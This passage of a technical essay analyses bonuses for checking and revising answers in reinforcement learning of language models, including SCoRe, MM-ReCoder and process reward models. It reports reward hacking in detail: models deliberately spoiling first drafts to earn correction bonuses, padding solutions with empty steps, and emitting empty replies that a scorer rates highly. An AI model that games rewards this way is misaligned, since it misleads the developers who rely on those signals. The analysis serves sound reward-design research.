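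Such probabilities can be lower than the sensor's accuracy suggests. In their example, the coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, but only 2 of the 108 squares have a coffee machine. When the sensor reports coffee, the agent has reached a machine with probability 0.65. Real checks may also be rare among the passages that a detector examines. If a detected check is real with probability 0.65, the potential should rise by 0.65v instead of v. For v = 0.05, the increase is 0.033.

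This brings back a small reward for repetition. If the program treats each detection as independent evidence, a second one raises the probability of at least one real check to 0.88 and a third to 0.96. The rewards for successive repetitions are 0.033, 0.011 and 0.004. If each performative check reduces the reward by 0.005, the first two repetitions still produce a net gain unless the program later takes the bonus back. The detections aren't independent, since a phrase the detector mistakes for a real check once will probably be mistaken for one again.

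In Parac and colleagues' example, the completed task has the highest potential, and their definition makes no exception for the last step. If an implementation follows the definition literally, the leftover potential rewards completing the task, which the task reward already does. A leftover potential for having checked the answer would reward something the outcome reward does not, so the potential of a checked status has to return to zero at the last step.

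### Entropy falls even when a check is needless

A developer could also reward a check for reducing uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. If the possibilities have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, their entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

The entropy H is zero when one possibility is certain, and highest when all are equally likely. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Setting the potential to −H makes the reward for a step equal to the reduction in entropy.

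The table applies this to whether the draft is right, using the same error rates for the check throughout. The last row gives the value of information, explained below.

| Probability that the draft is right | 0.60 (hard) | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 (easy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy before the check | 0.673 | 0.500 | 0.325 | 0.098 |
| Entropy if the check reports no fault | 0.385 | 0.206 | 0.114 | 0.029 |
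| Entropy if it reports a fault | 0.436 | 0.637 | 0.691 | 0.406 |
| Average reduction | 0.269 | 0.191 | 0.113 | 0.026 |
| Value of information | 0.111 | 0.028 | 0 | 0 |

On the easy problem, a fault report raises the model's entropy from 0.098 to 0.406. But such reports are rare, and on average a check reduces entropy by 0.026 nats. At a reward of 1 per nat and without a repayment, this is just enough to make the needless check worthwhile, as it was with the log-probability of the true answer. The incentive is stronger at 0.90, where the check is also needless but earns 0.113.

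The average reduction in uncertainty can never be negative if the beliefs are calibrated. *Myopic Policy Bounds for Information Acquisition POMDPs* (2016) defines information gain as the expected reduction in any non-negative, concave function of the beliefs. The earlier argument about squares applies to all such functions, with the inequality reversed because they are concave.

Entropy needs no answer key, but this also makes the reward for reducing it easier to inflate. If empty assurances raise the model's confidence in its draft from 0.6 to 0.9, entropy falls by 0.348, more than it does after a real check on the hard problem. The log-probability that TIPS uses does not have this weakness.

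Entropy is also the same whether the model is certain the draft is wrong or certain it is right. On the hard problem, a draft with a reported fault has an entropy of 0.436. Revising it gives a draft that is right half the time, which raises the entropy to its maximum of 0.693. The revision therefore receives a penalty of 0.257, even though it makes a right answer three times as likely. If the program keeps this penalty and gives it a weight above about 1.14, the model does better by submitting a draft it believes is wrong. Measuring entropy over the possible answers to the question avoids this problem, because replacing the draft does not by itself change what the model believes about the true answer.

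### The value of information

The value of information is the value of a check from the section on fixed bonuses, meaning the gain in expected reward from acting on its result. As a formula, it is

Σ P(z) max E[reward | action, z] − max E[reward | action].

The sum runs over the possible results z, and each maximum is over the available actions, here submitting the draft or revising it. On the hard problem, the model submits after a clean result and revises after a fault report, which gives

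0.62 × 0.871 + 0.38 × 0.45 − 0.60 = 0.111.

Subtracting the 0.02 for the check leaves the familiar 0.091. On the easy problem, neither result changes the action, so the value is zero.

The general definition of information gain covers this case if the developer chooses a suitable function, such as the probability that the best available answer is wrong. On average, the check leaves this probability at 0.02 on the easy problem and lowers it from 0.40 to 0.27 on the hard one. If the function also includes a penalty for revising, the expected reduction is the value of information. *Task-Directed Exploration in Continuous POMDPs for Robotic Manipulation of Articulated Objects* (2022) draws a similar distinction for robots, replacing the usual reward for reducing entropy with one that measures uncertainty relevant to the task.

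An experiment with simulated insects shows how much the distinction can matter. In *Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows*, Heinonen, Biferale and colleagues (2022) simulated a search for the source of a smell that the wind carried past only now and then. A method called infotaxis, which always makes the move with the largest expected reduction in entropy, took on average 75.5 steps more than the shortest path. A method that considered the distance to the source as well as entropy took 43.8 more, and a nearly optimal policy took 39.1 more.

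The ranking changed when the air was more turbulent than the searcher assumed. Infotaxis then took 174.5 extra steps, while the previously near-optimal policy took 349.1. Reducing uncertainty may therefore be the safer aim when the estimates behind the value of information are poor, for instance when a model badly misjudges how often its revisions succeed.

Heinonen and colleagues also prove that any function of the searcher's beliefs can serve as a potential without changing the best policy. They used a function of the distance to the source, averaged over the places where the source might be. They could not reach comparable results on their large grid without this potential, but on grids of about 100 points it was unnecessary and even harmful. They warn against rewarding each detection of the smell, which corresponds to giving a fixed bonus for each check.

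For language models, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Markovian*, connect the usefulness of reflection to uncertainty about the problem. In their example with four equally likely answers, a policy that can't react to feedback finds the right answer a quarter of the time, while a policy that rules out each failed answer always finds it. They also note that a model that has memorized the answers to its training problems has no reason to reflect on those problems. In the terms used here, repeated training can turn a hard problem into an easy one and remove the value of checking it.

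Zhang and colleagues' comparison assumes feedback on each attempt, which a model usually lacks once it is in use. Their training method instead teaches the model to change strategy when its beliefs conflict with the rewards it has seen. On mathematics problems, the method got better results than ordinary outcome training while using up to 50% fewer tokens. They found no strong correlation between how often the models reflected and how well they performed.

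### Potentials on what an agent has learned

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) extends the 1999 theorem to rewards for learning. Each state in a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP) combines the agent's current situation with everything it has observed so far. A policy for a BAMDP is a complete method of learning, because it determines how the agent acts after any series of observations.

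They divide the value of such a state into the value of opportunity and the value of information. The value of opportunity is what the situation would be worth to an agent that still had its initial beliefs, and the value of information is the rest. An agent watching a television that flips randomly between channels may observe a great deal, but the value of information is zero if none of it helps the agent earn more reward.

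In Lidayan and colleagues' framework, information gain is a potential difference. The potential is minus the entropy of the agent's beliefs about its environment, so with γ = 1 the added reward is the reduction in entropy. They prove that adding a potential difference on combined states of environment and beliefs leaves the best learning method unchanged, and that no other form of added reward guarantees this in every environment. But they note that information gain could still distract an agent when there are many irrelevant facts to learn.

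A test of the theorem used two slot machines that paid out with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. The agent had ten pulls and did not know which machine was better. An outer training process, which adjusted the agent's strategy, received extra rewards based on how often the agent had pulled the first machine that paid out. Giving these rewards as a potential difference helped the process find the best strategy sooner, but giving them as plain rewards taught the agent to stay with the first machine that paid out, even when it was the worse one.

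Lidayan and colleagues object to how Forbes and colleagues take the reward back at the end of each episode. They argue that this is inappropriate for a potential that measures information, because an agent does not forget what it has learned when an episode ends. Whether the objection applies to checking depends on what the model learned. Knowing that a particular draft is right has no further use after submission, so the potential for that knowledge should return to zero. But skill at finding mistakes carries over to the next problem, so the objection applies to it.

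For rewards that carry over, they prove a weaker guarantee about the policies an agent learns. If a potential has an upper limit and never falls during training, the rewards it adds must eventually become negligible, and from then on the policy with the highest total reward is close to optimal for the task. Their example has 100 levers, only one of which gives a task reward. A potential equal to the number of different levers tried encourages the agent to explore, but stops adding reward once the agent has tried them all.

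A checked status does not meet these conditions, because it falls to zero with every new question. The total number of checks during training never falls, but it has no upper limit. A closer match to the levers would be the number of training problems the model has checked at least once. The developer would reward only the first check on each problem, so the bonus would disappear once the model had checked them all. Another candidate is the highest accuracy that the model's verdicts have reached so far on a fixed set of drafts. This rewards skill instead of activity, but a single check would rarely raise the accuracy enough to show which steps helped.

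Another of their experiments suggests why a potential that never falls can be easier to learn from. A car in a valley must rock back and forth to build enough speed to climb out. When it was rewarded for its distance from the bottom, it learned to avoid the goal so it could keep collecting the reward. Using the current distance as a potential removed that incentive but didn't help the car learn, possibly because the car lost reward whenever it rolled back. Using a smoothed record of the greatest distance so far helped it reach the goal sooner. The penalty for revising a checked draft is like the loss for rolling back, since it comes just before the step that may improve the answer.

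The weaker guarantee applies only after the potential has nearly stopped rising. A training run that uses each problem once or twice may end before then. Until that point, a bonus for the first check on each problem works like the capped bonus described earlier.

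## Bonuses for revising an answer

A revision, unlike a check, changes the draft, so a program with an answer key can grade the draft before and after the revision and base a bonus on the difference between the two grades.

### Any change, repairs only, or the signed change

Let r be 1 for a right draft and 0 for a wrong one, and let b be the size of the bonus. A developer could give b for any revision, or only for a revision that turns a wrong draft into a right one. A developer could also give b times the change in r, which adds b when a revision makes a wrong draft right and subtracts b when it makes a right draft wrong. The table shows the total bonus for several sequences of drafts.

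| Successive drafts | Any change | Wrong to right only | Signed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, then reworded | b | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, right | b | b | b |
| Right, wrong | b | 0 | −b |
| Right, wrong, right | 2b | b | 0 |
| Right, wrong, right, wrong, right | 4b | 2b | 0 |

A bonus for any change has the same weakness as a fixed bonus per check, since a model can earn it by rewording a right answer. *ManimCode* (2026), which trains a model to revise programs for educational animations, gives no reward for near-duplicates of the draft, to discourage trivial changes.

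A bonus given only for repairs can be exploited, though it looks safer because every repair improves the draft. It subtracts nothing when the model spoils a draft, so a model that knows the right answer can repeatedly break and fix it. In the running example, each revision lowers the reward by 0.05, so breaking and fixing the answer once lowers it by 0.10, and every such round yields a net gain if the bonus b exceeds 0.10. The simulated bicycle's reward had the same flaw.

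The signed change stops these loops. Over a whole episode it adds up to b × (r of the last draft − r of the first draft), which is zero if the model starts and ends with a right answer. But the total still depends on the first draft, so the model can increase it by writing a wrong answer first.

On the easy problem, the model earns 0.98 by submitting its best answer at once. If it first writes a deliberate error and then replaces it with its best answer, it earns 0.98(1 + b) − 0.05, which is more once b exceeds about 0.05. On the hard problem, the model earns 0.691 + 0.13b by checking and revising honestly. It earns 0.60(1 + b) − 0.05 by starting with a deliberate error, which is more only if b exceeds 0.30. The incentive to write a wrong first draft is therefore strongest on problems that the model can already solve.

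### SCoRe and the collapse into not revising

The best-known use of the signed bonus is SCoRe, a Google DeepMind training method described in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024). The model answers a question, then receives an instruction to rewrite the solution because there might be an error in it. The instruction is the same whether the answer was right or wrong. Every episode contains exactly two drafts, so a model that keeps its first answer must copy it as the second draft.

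Without special training, Gemini 1.5 Flash became less accurate when it revised its answers. On 500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark, 52.6% of its first drafts were right, but only 41.4% of its second drafts were. The second draft corrected a wrong answer on 4.6% of the problems and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 15.8%. Training the model to imitate examples of good corrections helped little. The best variant gained 1.8 percentage points from the first draft to the second. Another variant, trained partly on examples in which both drafts were right, never turned a wrong answer right or a right one wrong.

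Reinforcement learning on the correctness of the second draft did not solve the problem either. Both drafts improved, but the gap between them did not grow, and before long the model rarely changed its answer. Kumar and colleagues call this behaviour collapse. They attribute it to two strategies that can both earn the full reward on the training problems. The model can learn to correct its first draft, or it can learn to get the first draft right and copy it. Only learning to correct errors helps on new problems where the first draft is wrong.

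Copying the first answer is also reasonable when revisions are poor. If the untrained model had kept every first answer, its final accuracy would have been 52.6% instead of 41.4%.

SCoRe has two training stages. Stage I rewards only the second draft and strongly penalizes changes in how the model writes the first. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the original model's. On mathematics, the first-draft penalty has a weight of 0.1, ten times that of the general penalty. Because the first drafts stay roughly the same, they still contain errors, and the model can increase its reward only by improving the second draft. Stage II then rewards both drafts and adds the bonus.

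### What the SCoRe bonus adds up to

Let r₁ and r₂ be the correctness of the two drafts. Stage II gives a reward of r₁ for the first draft and r₂ for the second, plus a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁) on the second. The total is

r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁) = (1 − α)r₁ + (1 + α)r₂.

| First draft | Second draft | Total | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 + α | 1.5 | 2 | 11 |
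| Right | Wrong | 1 − α | 0.5 | 0 | −9 |
| Right | Right | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If α is greater than 1, a wrong draft followed by a right one earns more than two right drafts. Kumar and colleagues recommend a value "ideally larger than 1.0" and used 10. Their trained model got 60.0% of first drafts and 64.4% of second drafts right, for an average total reward of 1.68. If it had got every first draft wrong and kept the same accuracy on the second, the average would have been 7.08.

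The bonus is one of three rewards that come from changes in a potential. The potential is α times the correctness of the current draft, and zero before the first draft and after submission. The full set of rewards would be αr₁ for the first draft, α(r₂ − r₁) for the second and −αr₂ at submission. These add up to zero, and together they would pass the earlier three-question test because the answer key and the text determine the potential. SCoRe uses only the second reward. The next table shows the effect of restoring the other two, with α = 10.

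| Payments included | Total | Wrong, then right | Right twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second draft only (SCoRe) | (1 − α)r₁ + (1 + α)r₂ | 11 | 2 |
| First and second drafts | r₁ + (1 + α)r₂ | 11 | 12 |
| Second draft and submission | (1 − α)r₁ + r₂ | 1 | −8 |
| All three | r₁ + r₂ | 1 | 2 |

The added reward for the first draft removes the advantage of a wrong start. The deduction at submission does not, although it was the missing step in most of the earlier cases. With only the deduction, two wrong drafts would total 0 and score higher than two right ones. Using both restores the original reward, r₁ + r₂, which includes credit for a right first draft regardless of the second.

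### Why first drafts did not get worse

The results on MATH show no sign of deliberate errors. The table compares SCoRe with versions that lack one component.

| Training | First draft right | Second draft right | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| Without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| Without Stage I | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| Training on single answers only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |

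First-draft accuracy was 60.0% with and without the bonus. The bonus added 1.8 points to second-draft accuracy, or nine problems out of 500, so the evidence that it helped is not very strong. Compared with the untrained model, SCoRe improved the gain between drafts by 15.6 points, and 14.4 of those came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones.

On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the share of correct first drafts fell from 53.7% before SCoRe to 52.4% after, a difference of two problems. The share of correct second drafts rose from 56.7% to 64.6%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bonus.

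The first drafts probably stayed stable mainly because of how the program assigned the rewards. The total in the table above affects the first draft only if the program credits that draft with later rewards. A diagram in the conference version of the paper (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the first draft received credit only for its own correctness, and that the bonus applied only to the second draft. Training therefore never directly rewarded a first draft for leaving room for improvement.

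The reward for the second draft is (1 + α)r₂ − αr₁, and r₁ is already fixed when the model writes that draft. The best second draft is therefore the one most likely to be right, whatever the value of α. On average, subtracting αr₁ does not change the direction of training, so the bonus with α = 10 has the same average effect as multiplying the reward for the second draft by 11. Training with that multiplier and no bonus would show whether the comparison with the first draft contributes anything, for instance by reducing noise.

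Kumar and colleagues also tried crediting the first draft with later rewards, using a discount of 0.8 and α = 1. The return for the first draft was then

r₁ + 0.8(2r₂ − r₁) = 0.2r₁ + 1.6r₂.

A correct first draft still increases this return, so the run did not test whether the model would make errors on purpose. The model learned not to revise. With α = 10, the return would have been −7r₁ + 8.8r₂, which rewards a wrong first draft.

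The penalty for drifting from the original model also discourages deliberate errors, but in Stage II it was much too weak to prevent them. Suppose the original model solves a problem half the time. The smallest change that makes every first draft wrong is to drop the right answers and keep the wrong ones in their original proportions. The KL divergence is then log 2, about 0.69, so a weight of 0.01 gives a penalty of 0.007. For a problem the model solves 98% of the time, the penalty is still only 0.04. A deliberate error could gain up to 9 if the first draft received credit for the total reward. Even the Stage I weight of 0.1 would raise the larger penalty only to 0.4.

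Kumar and colleagues also trained Gemma 2, an open model with 2 billion parameters, to write three successive drafts. First-draft accuracy on MATH rose from 16.8% to 23.0%, so again there was no sign of deliberate errors. But the bonus did not preserve the gap between the first and third drafts that Stage I had created. It fell from 6.6 points at the end of Stage I to 1.0 point after Stage II, as the first draft caught up.

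### Why a developer might not want invariance

Kumar and colleagues wanted to separate two strategies that score equally in training, rather than to preserve the optimal policies. If only the last answer counts, a model that always repairs its errors and a model that is always right on the first try both earn 1. Both are optimal, so an invariant bonus leaves them tied, though it might still change which strategy a model learns first.

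This is a good reason to look beyond invariance, but a bonus on the total reward has limits. With r₁ + r₂ as the reward, getting both drafts right earns 2, while correcting a wrong first draft earns only 1. The bonus makes them equal at α = 1. Above that, it favours the correction, so it also rewards a model for making the error on purpose. The developer can avoid this by changing which draft gets credit for the bonus, as SCoRe does by applying it to the second draft alone.

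An experiment with smaller models supports the point about the tie. In *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to write and then correct short programs. They gave the whole episode, including the first draft, the reward

(r₂ − r₁) + w × r₁,

where r₁ and r₂ are the shares of tests that each draft passes. With w = 1, the terms in r₁ cancel and the total is r₂, as it would be if a fully repaid bonus accompanied the outcome reward. The model did not learn to correct itself. With w = 0, the reward is the signed change alone, and the model raised it "often by deliberately decreasing" the score of the first draft. Cho and colleagues settled on w = 0.5.

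They also tried SCoRe's first stage, but training collapsed. They suspect that small models copy too much of their first draft, so a strong penalty for changing the first draft also prevents changes to the second. When the second draft was wrong, it was almost identical to the first in 93% of cases for one small model, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

### A bonus that made first drafts worse

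Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure the problem most clearly in *MM-ReCoder*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write code that reproduces a chart from an image. After the first draft, the model sees the chart its code produced, or the error message, and writes a second draft. A program scores each draft by comparing its chart's text, colours, type and layout with the original's.

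In one experiment, the reward for the whole episode was the second draft's score, plus 0.1 if that score beat the first draft's by any margin. The bonus is one-sided because nothing is subtracted when the second draft is worse.

| | No bonus | Bonus of 0.1 | Bonus of 0.1, and half credit for the first draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-draft score | 81.8 | 66.7 | 85.0 |
| First drafts that run | 91.8% | 64.5% | 96.5% |
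| Second-draft score | 83.9 | 84.3 | 85.5 |
| Charts that improve | 3.4% | 87.5% | 2.2% |
| Second draft repeats the code | 46.9% | 0.3% | 55.6% |

With the bonus, the share of charts that improved in the second draft rose from 3.4% to 87.5%. This increase overstates the gain in self-correction, because second drafts scored only 0.4 points higher than without the bonus, while first drafts scored 15.1 points lower. Tang and colleagues describe the poor first drafts as intentional. Larger bonuses also produced poor first drafts, and a bonus of 0.5 lowered the second-draft score to 77.7 as well.

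Giving half credit for the first draft prevented this, but then the model rarely improved its charts. Tang and colleagues explain the copying by noting that, before reinforcement learning, the model's revisions made working charts slightly worse on average, so it got more reward by repeating code that already ran. This explanation fits the hard and easy problems of the running example.

The half credit still leaves some incentive to write a worse first draft. Lowering the first score by 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, loses 0.01 of reward but can earn the 0.1 bonus. The model did not learn to do this, perhaps because better code raised both scores and was easier to find.

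The table below compares these rewards with those of Cho and colleagues, treating every draft as simply right or wrong.

| Reward for the whole episode | Wrong, then right | Right twice | Result for first drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues, w = 0 | 1 | 0 | Got worse in training |
| Cho and colleagues, w = 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 45.0% right |
| Tang and colleagues, bonus of 0.1 | 1.1 | 1 | Score fell from 81.8 to 66.7 |
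| Tang and colleagues, with half credit | 1.1 | 1.5 | Score rose from 81.8 to 85.0 |

The result for w = 0.5 is surprising, because this reward still favours a wrong first draft. Yet the model got 45.0% of first drafts right, close to the 46.4% it reached when Cho and colleagues trained only the second draft. Its second drafts were right 54.2% of the time, compared with 48.6%. Copying may again explain this. If the second draft repeats the first, the reward is half that draft's score, so a model that tends to copy still gains by writing better first drafts. With w = 0, a copied draft always earns zero, so the model no longer has this incentive. A model that revised more freely might learn to make deliberate errors in its first drafts at w = 0.5 too.

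Other methods give a different reward for each outcome. *SRPO* gives 0.5 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.25 for keeping a right one, nothing for failing to correct an error, and −0.25 for spoiling a right answer. If the model reflected several times, spoiling a right answer and then correcting it would earn a net 0.25. *SRPO* also gives an accuracy reward for the first solution. As long as that reward exceeds 0.25, keeping a right first solution earns more in total than correcting a wrong one.

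*Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Han, Di and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar four-way scale in its second training stage. Correcting an error earns the most, and spoiling a right answer earns the least. A right answer left unchanged earns no revision bonus, and only the final answer earns the accuracy reward at this stage. A corrected error therefore earns more than a right first answer, and the reward applies to the whole response, including the first answer. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this stage raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 43.9% to 48.0%. That comparison gives only one accuracy per benchmark, so it would not show whether first answers got worse.

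### Training revisions on drafts the model cannot change

A developer can remove the incentive by training only the revision. Tang and colleagues had the model write one first draft for each chart, then sampled eight second drafts from it and compared them with each other. Because all eight revise the same draft, they differ only in the quality of the revision, and training neither rewards nor penalizes the first draft. After this training, the model improved 14.4% of charts and made 8.4% worse.

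*ScRPO* (2025) collects wrong answers from earlier training, has the model try again, and credits only the text of the correction. Because the prompt states that the earlier answer was wrong, the model learns to repair answers but not when to leave one alone. *ManimCode* trains its reviser on drafts from an earlier version of the model. If the original program already runs, a judge compares the revision with it, and a revision that fails to run receives −1. A near-duplicate receives zero, so copying is still safer when a revision is likely to break the program.

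Stored drafts stop reflecting the model's current errors as it learns. In one experiment by Kumar and colleagues, a model trained on a fixed set of first drafts kept improving at correcting those drafts but got worse at correcting its own new ones. When they removed freshly written first drafts from SCoRe's training, the gain from the first draft to the second fell from 4.4 points to 0.2. The shared drafts in *MM-ReCoder* avoid this problem because the current model writes them.

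After that stage, Tang and colleagues ran a second one that trained both drafts, with only the last draft's score as the reward. The first-draft score reached 83.7 and the second 86.0, the highest in their comparison of training strategies, and the model improved 12.1% of charts. When they added the revision bonus and half credit for the first draft to this second stage, the second-draft score was 83.5, and the model repeated its code on 81.1% of charts.

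## Differences between the scores of successive reasoning steps

A process reward model scores every step of a solution, including steps that check earlier work. The score usually lies between 0 and 1 and estimates whether the reasoning so far is correct.

Training such a model requires a label for every step. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) produced the labels automatically. Another model wrote eight completions of the solution from the end of each step, and the step counted as correct if at least one completion reached the right answer. This criterion is lenient, since a step from which the other model succeeds only 30% of the time would still count as correct with probability 1 − 0.7⁸, about 0.94. A needless check rarely makes a solution harder to complete, so it will usually count as correct too. Redundancy is a known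 problem, and *PRMBench* (2025) tests whether these models detect steps that add nothing to the solution.

### Why adding up the scores rewards extra steps

With step-level rewards, training maximizes the expected sum of the scores (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*). If every score is positive, every extra step raises the sum. A check that scores 0.95 adds 0.95, much like a fixed bonus. This sum takes no differences between scores and never subtracts what an earlier step added, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls process reward models a direct application of potential-based shaping.

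Gao and colleagues showed in 2024 that rewarding a model with the sum of its step scores can make it much less accurate. They used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small general model, on mathematics problems. The reward was 5 for a right answer plus the score of each step, so six needless checks scored at 0.95 each would add 5.7, more than a right answer. Training on the outcome reward alone raised accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 24.90% to 30.58%. With the step scores added, accuracy dropped to 11.16% after one pass through the training questions, less than half the starting level, and fell further in later passes.

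The model had learned to write many short, empty steps. In one solution, the real steps scored 0.93 to 0.98, and the model then added steps with just a single word, such as "nothing", or an emoji. Some of these scored only 0.12 to 0.20, but the solution's total was 146.42, of which at most 5 could come from the right answer.

Correcting for length did not reliably solve the problem. When Gao and colleagues deliberately padded correct solutions, those with nonsense steps still scored higher than the originals, even with a constant penalty per step. Dividing the scores by the number of steps favoured solutions that repeated their last sentence enough times.

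### The Clip and Delta rules

Gao and colleagues proposed two changes. One of them, Clip, subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero, so a step that scores below the threshold gets a penalty equal to the shortfall and every other step gets zero.

Delta uses differences. If uₖ is the score of step k in a solution of K steps, the payments are

- uₖ − uₖ₊₁ for every step before the next-to-last,
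- uₖ for the next-to-last step,
- 0 for the last step, which the outcome reward already covers.

The table shows accuracy on MATH when the model always writes its most likely token, and when it samples at random.

| Reward | Most likely token | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Outcome only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Outcome and step scores (one pass) | 11.16% | 14.68% |
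| Outcome and Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| Outcome and Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| Outcome, Clip and Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

Both rules prevented the collapse, but their advantage over the outcome reward was small. Across six models, using both rules together changed accuracy by −0.42 to +0.86 points when the model always chose the most likely token, and raised it by 0.41 to 1.84 points with random sampling.

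### Delta pays one step too early

Delta looks like a potential difference with Φ = −u, but its reward for step k depends on the score of step k + 1, and the model has not written that step yet.

The effect appears in the return-to-go. From step k onwards, the payments add up to

(uₖ − uₖ₊₁) + (uₖ₊₁ − uₖ₊₂) + … + u_{K−1} = uₖ.

Gao and colleagues prove in their appendix that the return-to-go is the step's own score plus the outcome reward, except at the last step, where it is the outcome reward alone. Delta therefore shifts the return for each possible step by that step's own score, whereas a true potential difference would shift all of them equally.

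For example, a solution might have three steps: a draft that scores 0.90, a redundant check that scores 0.95, and submission. Delta gives the draft a reward of 0.90 − 0.95 = −0.05, the check 0.95 and submission 0. If each reward is instead given one step later, the check receives −0.05 and submission receives 0.95. The rewards from the check onwards then add up to 0.90, the draft's score, which the check can't change.

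The next table varies what the model does after the draft. It leaves out the outcome reward, which is the same under both rules.

| What follows the draft | Its score | Return-to-go under Delta | Return-to-go if paid one step later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant check, then submission | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Poor step, then submission | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Immediate submission | – | 0 | 0.90 |

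With the delay, the draft receives no reward when the model writes it, but later rewards still add up to 0.90, so the return-to-go from the draft depends on the draft's own score. Giving the draft a reward of −0.90 when the model writes it removes this dependence. The rewards are then −0.90, −0.05 and 0.95, which add up to zero. They are the differences of a genuine potential that is zero at the question and after submission, and equals the negative of the latest score in between.

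Timing matters because PPO credits a step only with rewards from that step onwards. This is normally harmless because a step can't affect earlier rewards, but under Delta it can. Adding the check lowers the draft's reward from 0.90 to −0.05, a loss of 0.95 that offsets the check's own reward. Since that loss falls on an earlier step, PPO leaves it out when crediting the check.

*Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (Xiao, Ramasubramanian and colleagues, 2019) compares two forms of the action-dependent potentials described earlier. The "look-ahead" form matches Delta, and the "look-back" form matches the delayed payments. Only the look-ahead form needs the correction that Wiewiora and colleagues pointed out. In a version of the car-in-a-valley task, the car learned to reach the goal in 10% of trials without advice, 40% with corrected look-ahead advice and 100% with look-back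 advice, though there were only ten trials. Xiao and colleagues attribute the poorer result for look-ahead to its reliance on a guess about the next action.

### A bounded total can still favour redundant checks

On the easy problem of the running example, a right answer is worth 1 instead of 5, so the check's score of 0.95 is worth 0.19. Submitting at once has an expected return-to-go of 0.98. Making the redundant check and then submitting the same draft has

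0.98 − 0.02 + 0.19 = 1.15.

Training therefore favours the check by 0.17. The model then faces the same choice with the same numbers, so training equally favours a second check that also scores 0.95.

The total for the whole episode ranks these choices in the opposite order. With a draft score of 0.90, worth 0.18, the total is 1.16 without a check, 1.14 with one and 1.12 with two. As Gao and colleagues claim, Delta keeps the total bounded. The total can't exceed the first step's score plus the outcome reward, so padding could never earn 146. But Delta is still not policy-invariant, because differences between the scores of the available steps can change which step looks best. The total also rewards a first step that the scorer rates highly.

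Delta can also be described as counting the current score and ignoring all later ones, as if the scores had a discount factor of 0 and the outcome reward a discount factor of 1. This can be useful if a high score really indicates a good step. Delta also rewards padding far less than the plain sum does, because an empty step that scores 0.15 earns only 0.03 of what a right answer earns.

The padding tests could not have revealed the remaining incentive, because they compared the total returns of solutions, and Delta makes those equal for solutions that share a first step and a final answer. The accuracy figures don't reveal it either, since a model can make redundant checks and still answer correctly.

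Clipping the scores before taking differences removes the incentive in this example. With a threshold of 0.90, chosen here for illustration, a check that scores 0.95 earns zero, the same as submitting, so the penalty of 0.02 makes submitting the better choice. This may partly explain why the two rules together did best. But clipping can also suppress useful checks. A check on the hard problem that scores 0.40 would lose 0.50, which is equivalent to 0.10 of a right answer and more than the 0.091 that the check gains.

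### Sums, averages and minimums since 2025

Later methods have mostly changed how step scores enter the reward, and few keep Delta's differences. *VeriGate* (2026) still sums scores over the rest of the solution, on the grounds that a good continuation suggests an earlier step was useful. A redundant check could therefore share the credit for good steps that follow it.

Averaging the step scores limits the total reward but still rewards padding. One reward that Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) tested in *ScalePRM* weights the share of correct steps at 0.4 and the scorer's final verdict at 0.6. If three of four steps are correct, adding 16 trivial correct steps raises the share from 0.75 to 0.95 and the reward by 0.08. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports that a model trained with averaged scores in its reward padded its solutions, making them long and repetitive. With this reward, a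 1.5-billion-parameter model had an average accuracy of 35.3%, compared with 37.2% with the outcome reward alone. Using the scores only to select which attempts to train on raised accuracy to 40.2%.

Rahman and colleagues got their best result when the reward was based only on the final verdict of a scorer that first explains its judgment of each step. Accuracy averaged 47.4% across six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% when the reward came from an answer key.

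*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the sum with the lowest score in the solution. Adding a redundant check that scores 0.95 then leaves the reward unchanged, or lowers it if every other step scores higher. Training with summed scores collapsed at training step 25. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the minimum instead averaged 49.3% without any answer key, compared with 48.3% for the outcome reward alone.

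The minimum is bounded but not policy-invariant, and the model eventually exploited it too. In runs without an answer key, the model learned to write nothing or irrelevant replies such as "Thank you", and the scorer rated these highly because it could not detect that no solution would follow. Adding the outcome reward for a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3%.

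### Crediting each step with its own score

The most relevant evidence on Delta's remaining incentive comes from *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (Zhao, Cao and Hu, 2026), which trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers with software tools. The paper credited each turn with the episode's outcome plus half of that turn's own score, both measured relative to other attempts at the same task. The credit did not include the scores of later turns, so it had almost the same form as Delta's return-to-go.

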